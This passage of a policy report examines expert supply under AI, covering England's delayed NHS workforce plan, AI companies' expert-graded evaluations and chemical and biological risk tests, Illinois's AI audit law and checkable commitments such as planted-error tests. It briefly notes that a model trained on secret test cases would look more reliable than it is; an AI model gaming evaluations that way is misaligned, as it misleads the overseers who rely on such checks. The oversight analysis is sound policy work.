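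The draft did not cut every group. Pulse's *NHS workforce plan must ensure GP numbers rise at faster rate* reports that England might need up to 23 percent more GPs by 2035 than in the 2023 plan, at the expense of hospital staff. That plan projected 49 percent more hospital consultants by 2036/37 but only 4 percent more fully qualified GPs.

### Objections to the draft

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, responded with a press release, *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026). It argued that the UK has 3.4 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 4.6 in Germany, and that parts of the NHS still struggle with decades-old technology. In June the BMA joined the Royal College of Nursing (RCN) and four other organisations in asking the government to pause the plan. The RCN's *NHS workforce plan ‘must be paused’* (2026) puts the planned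 growth in nurses at 50,000 over a decade, down from between 170,000 and 190,000.

These organisations represent staff, so they have an interest in the outcome, but past NHS productivity growth supports their doubts. The government wants productivity to grow by 2 percent a year for three years. The Health Foundation reports that it grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year between 1996/97 and 2018/19, and that experts consulted in 2025 expected about 1 percent a year over the next decade. If productivity grows by 0.7 percent a year for three years instead of 2 percent, the NHS will need about 4 percent more staff to do the same work.

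The experts assumed that current trends would continue, and AI has improved greatly since 2025, so their estimate may be too low. But time saved by technology does not automatically go to patients. When the Health Foundation asked clinical staff how they would use a spare hour, 27 percent chose patient care and 17 percent chose less overtime.

The draft also argued that a 50 percent rise in the number of doctors over ten years had not improved access or outcomes. This is weak evidence that more doctors would be useless, because the population aged over the same period and the pandemic left a long backlog, so care might have been worse without the extra doctors. But it does suggest that more doctors achieve little without the equipment and support staff they need.

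The BMA complained that there were too few doctors and that some, including fully qualified GPs, were unemployed. Both can be true, because patients may need more care than the NHS has money to provide, and doctors leaving their general posts may outnumber the places in specialty training. More medical students would lengthen the queue for those places unless the government also paid for later training and jobs. A shared first stage of training therefore saves money only if people can move on from it. The 2025 plan promised 1,000 more specialty training posts over three years, according to Pulse.

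England may still need to train as many people even if NHS staff numbers grow more slowly, because the government also wants to recruit fewer from abroad. It aims to cut the overseas share of new staff from 34 percent to 10 percent by 2035. With that smaller overseas share, the NHS would need 36 percent more UK recruits if it hired the same number of people each year. Total hiring could fall by more than a quarter before it needed fewer UK recruits than it does now.

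Overseas recruitment has also been England's quickest way to correct a planning mistake. According to the Health Foundation, more than 10 percent of newly registered nurses have trained abroad in every year since 1990/91. Even so, the number of new nurses has swung markedly, according to an RCN report described in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *From Boom to Bust* (2026). If the government succeeds in limiting recruitment from abroad, it will have less room for error in deciding how many people to train at home.

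### The delay into 2027

The government originally meant to publish the new NHS workforce plan in summer 2025, according to Pulse. It then promised it for autumn 2025 (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Streeting pledges autumn workforce plan as MPs discuss ten-year health plan*, 2025), and later for spring 2026. In July 2026 the health secretary, James Murray, told MPs that the work was largely done. A senior official blamed the delay partly on possible political change after the prime minister stepped down (Pulse, *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’*). Yvette Cooper replaced Murray on 20 July (Marshall, *Yvette Cooper named health secretary*, 2026).

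The government had still not published the final plan by 3 December 2026, when PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026) reported that it was due in the new year. Students hoping to start medical school in autumn 2027 had to apply by October 2026, before they could read it.

A final plan could treat the draft's view of AI as a forecast to test. The Health Foundation recommends regular review points at which planners can change training numbers as evidence improves. The government could then keep places in the shared early years of medical training and cut posts in a specialty only after AI had measurably reduced that specialty's workload.

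Outside checks would help too. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Karin Smyth (2025) promised independent scrutiny of the new modelling. According to the Royal College of Physicians (RCP), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, had already recommended choosing the assumptions in "transparent and systematic consultation" with outside groups. In their June letter, the six organisations complained of little meaningful engagement since the formal consultation.

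### Signals for changing intake

Planners who revise intake regularly need to decide what evidence would lead them to change it. Roberfroid and colleagues recommend using several indicators together. Their indicators cover the ordinary job market, but a profession that oversees AI also needs to measure how well people and AI find errors.

| Signal | Reason to raise intake | Reason to lower intake | How it can mislead |
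|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI errors that experts catch | The number is steady or rising | Large tests find almost none, even with new equipment and unfamiliar patients | Rare errors may not appear in the test |
| Experts' unaided error rates | They rise despite regular practice | They stay low and there are experts to spare | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
| Vacancies | Posts stay empty while pay rises | Qualified people cannot find work | Employers may remove posts to save money |
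| Workload | Overtime and waiting times grow | Experts have too little work to maintain their skills | Bad management can cause long waits |
| Rules on who may sign off work | The law requires expert checks on more AI output | The law lets AI or other staff sign off alone | Governments may delay or reverse the change |

If experts' unaided error rates are rising because they rarely work without AI and are losing skill, a hospital should give them more unaided practice before it adds trainees. New trainees who learned in the same conditions would probably have the same weakness.

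Vacancies reflect today's job market, but a student who starts in 2027 may not qualify until 2037 or later, so vacancies are a better guide to quick measures, such as persuading people to delay retirement or offering conversion courses. Error rates and changes in the law are more useful for deciding how many students to admit, especially if the same trend appears in two or three successive reviews.

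A change in the rules on who may sign off work could reduce demand faster than any other signal in the table, but governments control its timing. A government could give five years' notice, about the length of specialty training in radiology, before letting AI report scans without a doctor. Doctors already in that training could finish it before the rule changed, and medical students could choose another specialty.

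## What can AI companies and regulators do themselves?

AI companies and regulators also need experts, and they can act without waiting for a national training plan. Companies pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to write tests for their models, grade the answers and look for dangerous knowledge. Hospitals, firms and universities paid for most of the training these experts bring. The companies use too little of the experts' time to cause a shortage in large professions, but in small fields, such as defence against chemical weapons, regulators who want an independent check may have to hire from the few people who already work for the companies.

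### How companies buy expert judgement

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to build HealthBench, a test of AI models' performance in health care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A later test, HealthBench Professional, uses clinicians' real conversations with a chatbot. At least three physicians judged each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

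The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks described earlier needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Other professionals reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average.

Grading also took a lot of time. For 220 of the tasks, experts compared the work of seven AI models with a professional's work. Each model made three attempts at every task and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. If graders judged one model at a time, grading each model took about a year of one person's full-time work, or about seven years for all seven.

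Companies also ask experts whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic describes such tests in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on the model's abilities and risks that it published with the release. Specialists planned catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time.

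Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, partly because it made mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed but noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, only three of them on chemistry. Those three disagreed so much that replacing one of them could have changed the result. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to assess these risks before release, although it had done so for some other risks.

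Another exercise tested how far AI can make up for missing specialists. Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and they scored slightly higher. But graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the two teams with specialists.

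The specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes, and the model had not mentioned this conflict. Five teams are too few to show much, but a hospital or company that relied on overall scores might decide it could do without specialists, even though they caught something the others missed. In Anthropic's wider tests, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

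### Does any of this add experts?

The professionals who worked on GDPval had gained their experience at organisations such as Massachusetts General Hospital, Boeing and the law firm White & Case. OpenAI gave them a short course in writing and grading tasks.

Contract work could still increase the supply of experts indirectly. Extra income may persuade an older lawyer to keep working, and better pay may attract students. People who grade AI output also get practice at finding its errors, which helps when they return to their ordinary jobs.

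Anthropic runs two programmes that come closer to training. Its STEM Fellows spend three months designing tests in their own field and finding where the model is confidently wrong. Anthropic pays them about $3,800 a week, or roughly $50,000 in total. Fellows must hold a doctorate, be completing one or have equivalent research experience, so the programme teaches existing scientists about AI rather than training new ones. Some fellows helped test Mythos 5.1 for dangerous knowledge.

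The separate Anthropic Fellows Program trains AI safety researchers and does not require a doctorate or experience in machine learning. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists four months of full-time research, with $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or around $125,000 per person in total. More than 35 percent of past fellows later worked full-time on safety at Anthropic, and others joined different organisations. The programme adds people who can oversee AI, but their expertise is in AI, not medicine or law.

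The claim that AI companies use experts without training any is nearly right for domain experts, but the companies use little of their time. Seven years of work spread over GDPval's 44 occupations is trivial for professions with hundreds of thousands of members. The companies probably affect the supply of experts far more through their products, if law firms and software companies buy AI instead of hiring juniors.

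Companies are also trying to reduce their need for experts. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent agreement among the experts themselves. This makes the grader a cheap substitute for experts in many routine comparisons. The agreement rate is weaker evidence that the grader would detect a rare, serious error, because it mostly reflects ordinary cases. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

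Better models are also harder to grade. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 did better than doctors on HealthBench Professional, even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. An average doctor may struggle to grade a model whose answers are usually better than their own. Companies may therefore need fewer hours of expert time, but from more experienced people, who take the longest to replace.

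### Auditors for Illinois by 2028

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The rule covers developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and build the most computationally intensive models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act and to assess its internal controls. It must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

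The governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026, just under 18 months before the audit rule starts. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes that period as the time available to build auditing expertise. A developer could probably finish its first audit late in 2028, which would give auditors up to another year.

The notice period is long enough to retrain people who already have most of the knowledge. An experienced financial auditor could learn how AI companies test their models, and a four-month fellowship would take only a fraction of the period. But an American needs about eight years to become a licensed engineer, and a student who started a biology doctorate in autumn 2026 would be unlikely to finish before 2031. The first audits will therefore depend on scientists who qualified before the law passed.

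The number of scientists the audits need depends on what the auditors check. The Act requires a developer to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps create a biological weapon. An auditor with no knowledge of chemistry can confirm that a panel of chemists met and that managers received its findings, but only another chemist could tell whether the panel was right. A shortage of experts probably won't stop the audits, but it could limit many of them to checking procedures.

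Levi and colleagues summarise the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as requiring auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (the most advanced ones). The Senate's version described this as experience of employing or contracting with people who have that expertise. Under that wording, an accountancy firm could hire a few specialists for each audit, and its competitors could hire the same ones.

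Requiring auditors to be independent reduces the already small number of experts who can do the work. The Senate's version prohibited a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and required the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the people involved. Suppose 40 people in a country can judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. If 30 of them work as testers for ten AI companies, three at each, only ten are left who work for none of the companies. An auditor could hire a rival's tester, but few companies would want that person reading their confidential reports.

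### Staffing public evaluators

Governments need people who can judge the auditors' work. Illinois developers must send their redacted audit reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In the Senate's version, the agency also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. An official without scientific knowledge could confirm that a summary had arrived on time, but not whether it was sensible. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a similar problem when only four of its staff oversaw the Astute submarines at the shipyard.

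Bills in Congress would add government evaluators, which would increase demand for these specialists. A public body has to compete with company pay. The STEM Fellows' stipend is equivalent to nearly $200,000 a year. The review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment estimates that Anthropic pays biology researchers with machine learning skills $150 to $250 an hour, or $300,000 to $500,000 a year full-time.

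Illinois could fund such salaries because the Act lets the agency charge large developers for the cost of administering it. If the agency hired ten specialists at $300,000 each and five developers shared the bill, each would pay $600,000 a year, or 0.12 percent of the lowest revenue at which the audit rule applies. But the agency would still be hiring people away from companies, hospitals and universities, so the total number of experts would not increase.

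A government could get more from a small team by using it to check samples of the auditors' work. If ten developers each make 20 important safety judgements a year and a specialist needs a week to repeat one, repeating them all would take about four full-time specialists. Repeating one in five, chosen without warning, would take less than one full-time specialist. But that specialist would have to cover several fields, so the government would probably need part-time experts from each.

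### Commitments an outsider could check

AI companies could promise to preserve the expertise they depend on. The table shows what five such commitments would cost a hypothetical company that pays 50 outside experts $200 an hour to review 20,000 pieces of AI output a year. A review takes half an hour with an AI checker and an hour without one. The company uses the checker, so it spends $2 million a year on reviews.

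| Commitment | Extra cost per year | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Do one review in ten without AI | $200,000 | Each expert's work log |
| Test every expert once a year with planted errors | $480,000 | Scores on cases that an auditor supplied |
| Keep ten specialists available one day a week | $800,000 | Contracts, and whether the specialists come when called |
| Pay for enough junior posts to replace the expertise used | $78,000 | How many juniors qualify |
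| Publish which checks depend on which experts | $100,000 | The list, compared with staff records |

Together these would cost about $1.66 million, which would nearly double the company's spending on expert review. That is about a third of 1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

**Unaided review.** Each expert would do 40 reviews a year without the checker. That is much less practice than American reactor operators need, although many of the experts also practise their profession elsewhere. The main weakness is that contractors usually work on their own computers, so the company cannot easily tell whether they have asked another AI system for help. The company could have them do these reviews in an office, but that would cost more.

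In the example, 50 people each spend 40 hours on the planted-error test, and preparing the 40 cases takes another 400 hours. A company that writes its own test can make it easy, so an auditor should choose the errors and keep them secret. The auditor would then need an expert who can invent convincing mistakes, and may have to hire from the small group described above.

Paying specialists a retainer to be available protects an AI company if it suddenly needs them, for instance because its automated checker has stopped working. But it adds nobody to the profession and may take specialists' time away from a hospital or regulator. Two companies could also retain the same person, and both would call that person on the same day if a fault affected both their models. Contracts should therefore state which company has first claim, and auditors should compare different companies' lists of retained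 specialists.

Funding junior posts is the only one of these commitments that increases the number of domain experts. The company uses 10,000 hours of expert time a year, equal to about five full-time jobs. If 4 percent of experts leave their profession each year, the company would need to train one person every five years to replace what it uses. A three-year post at $130,000 a year for pay and supervision would cost $390,000, or $78,000 a year when spread over those five years.

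This is cheap because the calculation leaves out the effect of the company's products on other employers. If its AI led law firms to stop hiring 500 juniors, replacing one expert every five years would hardly help. An AI company also has no patients or court cases, so it would usually have to pay a hospital or law firm to provide the training. The main weakness, as with any training subsidy, is that the hospital or firm might spend the money on posts it would have funded anyway. To check this, an outsider would have to compare the total number of posts before and after.

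A company could publish a list of its important safety checks, stating for each one how many people can do it, how many of them also work for other companies, and how long it would take to replace them. An entry based on the Mythos 5.1 tests might be "Chemical weapons assessment: three experts, ratings divided, no outside review before release". A regulator that collected these lists could see which specialists the whole industry relied on.

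Rivals could also use the list to decide whom to recruit, and an attacker might use it to find the weakest check. The company could publish numbers without names and show the full list only to its auditor. The list could still omit a dependency the company hadn't noticed, such as a retired scientist everyone calls when the written instructions are unclear.

### Making the commitments binding

A company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, but the Illinois Act makes some promises enforceable by requiring large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer included a planted-error test in its framework, skipping the test could lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

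The first penalty is less than the $1.66 million the invented company would save by dropping all five commitments for a year. A larger fine would help, but bad publicity after a failed audit might matter more to a company that sells to hospitals and governments.

The framework is also limited to catastrophic risks, so it would cover experts in biological weapons but probably not the radiologists who test a medical product. A developer can remove a commitment from its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because the Act penalises developers for breaking their commitments, a cautious lawyer will advise them to commit to less. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for every framework, such as a yearly test of the experts behind each important judgement.

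### Who could be made to pay?

Developers are the easiest group to charge for checks on the models themselves because there are few of them, they have large revenues, and Illinois already makes them pay for the audits and the state's costs. An auditor who relies on a developer for next year's contract may be reluctant to criticise it, even though the Senate's version prohibited payments that depend on the result. The state could reduce this pressure by collecting the money and choosing the auditor.

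Deployers, such as hospitals and law firms, decide how many juniors to hire and how much work people do without AI, so a rule requiring unaided practice would apply to the organisations that can arrange it. But some deployers buy AI because they are short of money or staff, which makes such a rule harder for them to follow. A government could charge all deployers a small levy and return the money to those that train juniors, so that a hospital with a good training programme would lose nothing.

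Insurers could pay for better checking if it reduces claims. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that companies will sell AI work with a guarantee and bear the cost when it goes wrong. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for errors that a group of hospitals misses. If a $480,000 programme of planted-error tests led to changes that cut those claims to $4 million, the insurer would gain by paying for it. This works for common errors with a record of past claims, but poorly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the insurer cannot estimate its cost. Insurers also need their own experts to judge which tests are useful.

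The case for public funding is strongest for things that many organisations can share. The same paper argues that governments should treat the means of verification, including reliable records of correct answers, as public goods. If 100 hospitals each prepared their own set of 40 cases with planted errors, at $80,000 a set, they would spend $8 million. A government could prepare ten sets for $800,000 and give each hospital a different one every year. It would have to keep the cases secret from AI developers and from the people taking the test, because a model trained on them would recognise the errors and look more reliable than it was.
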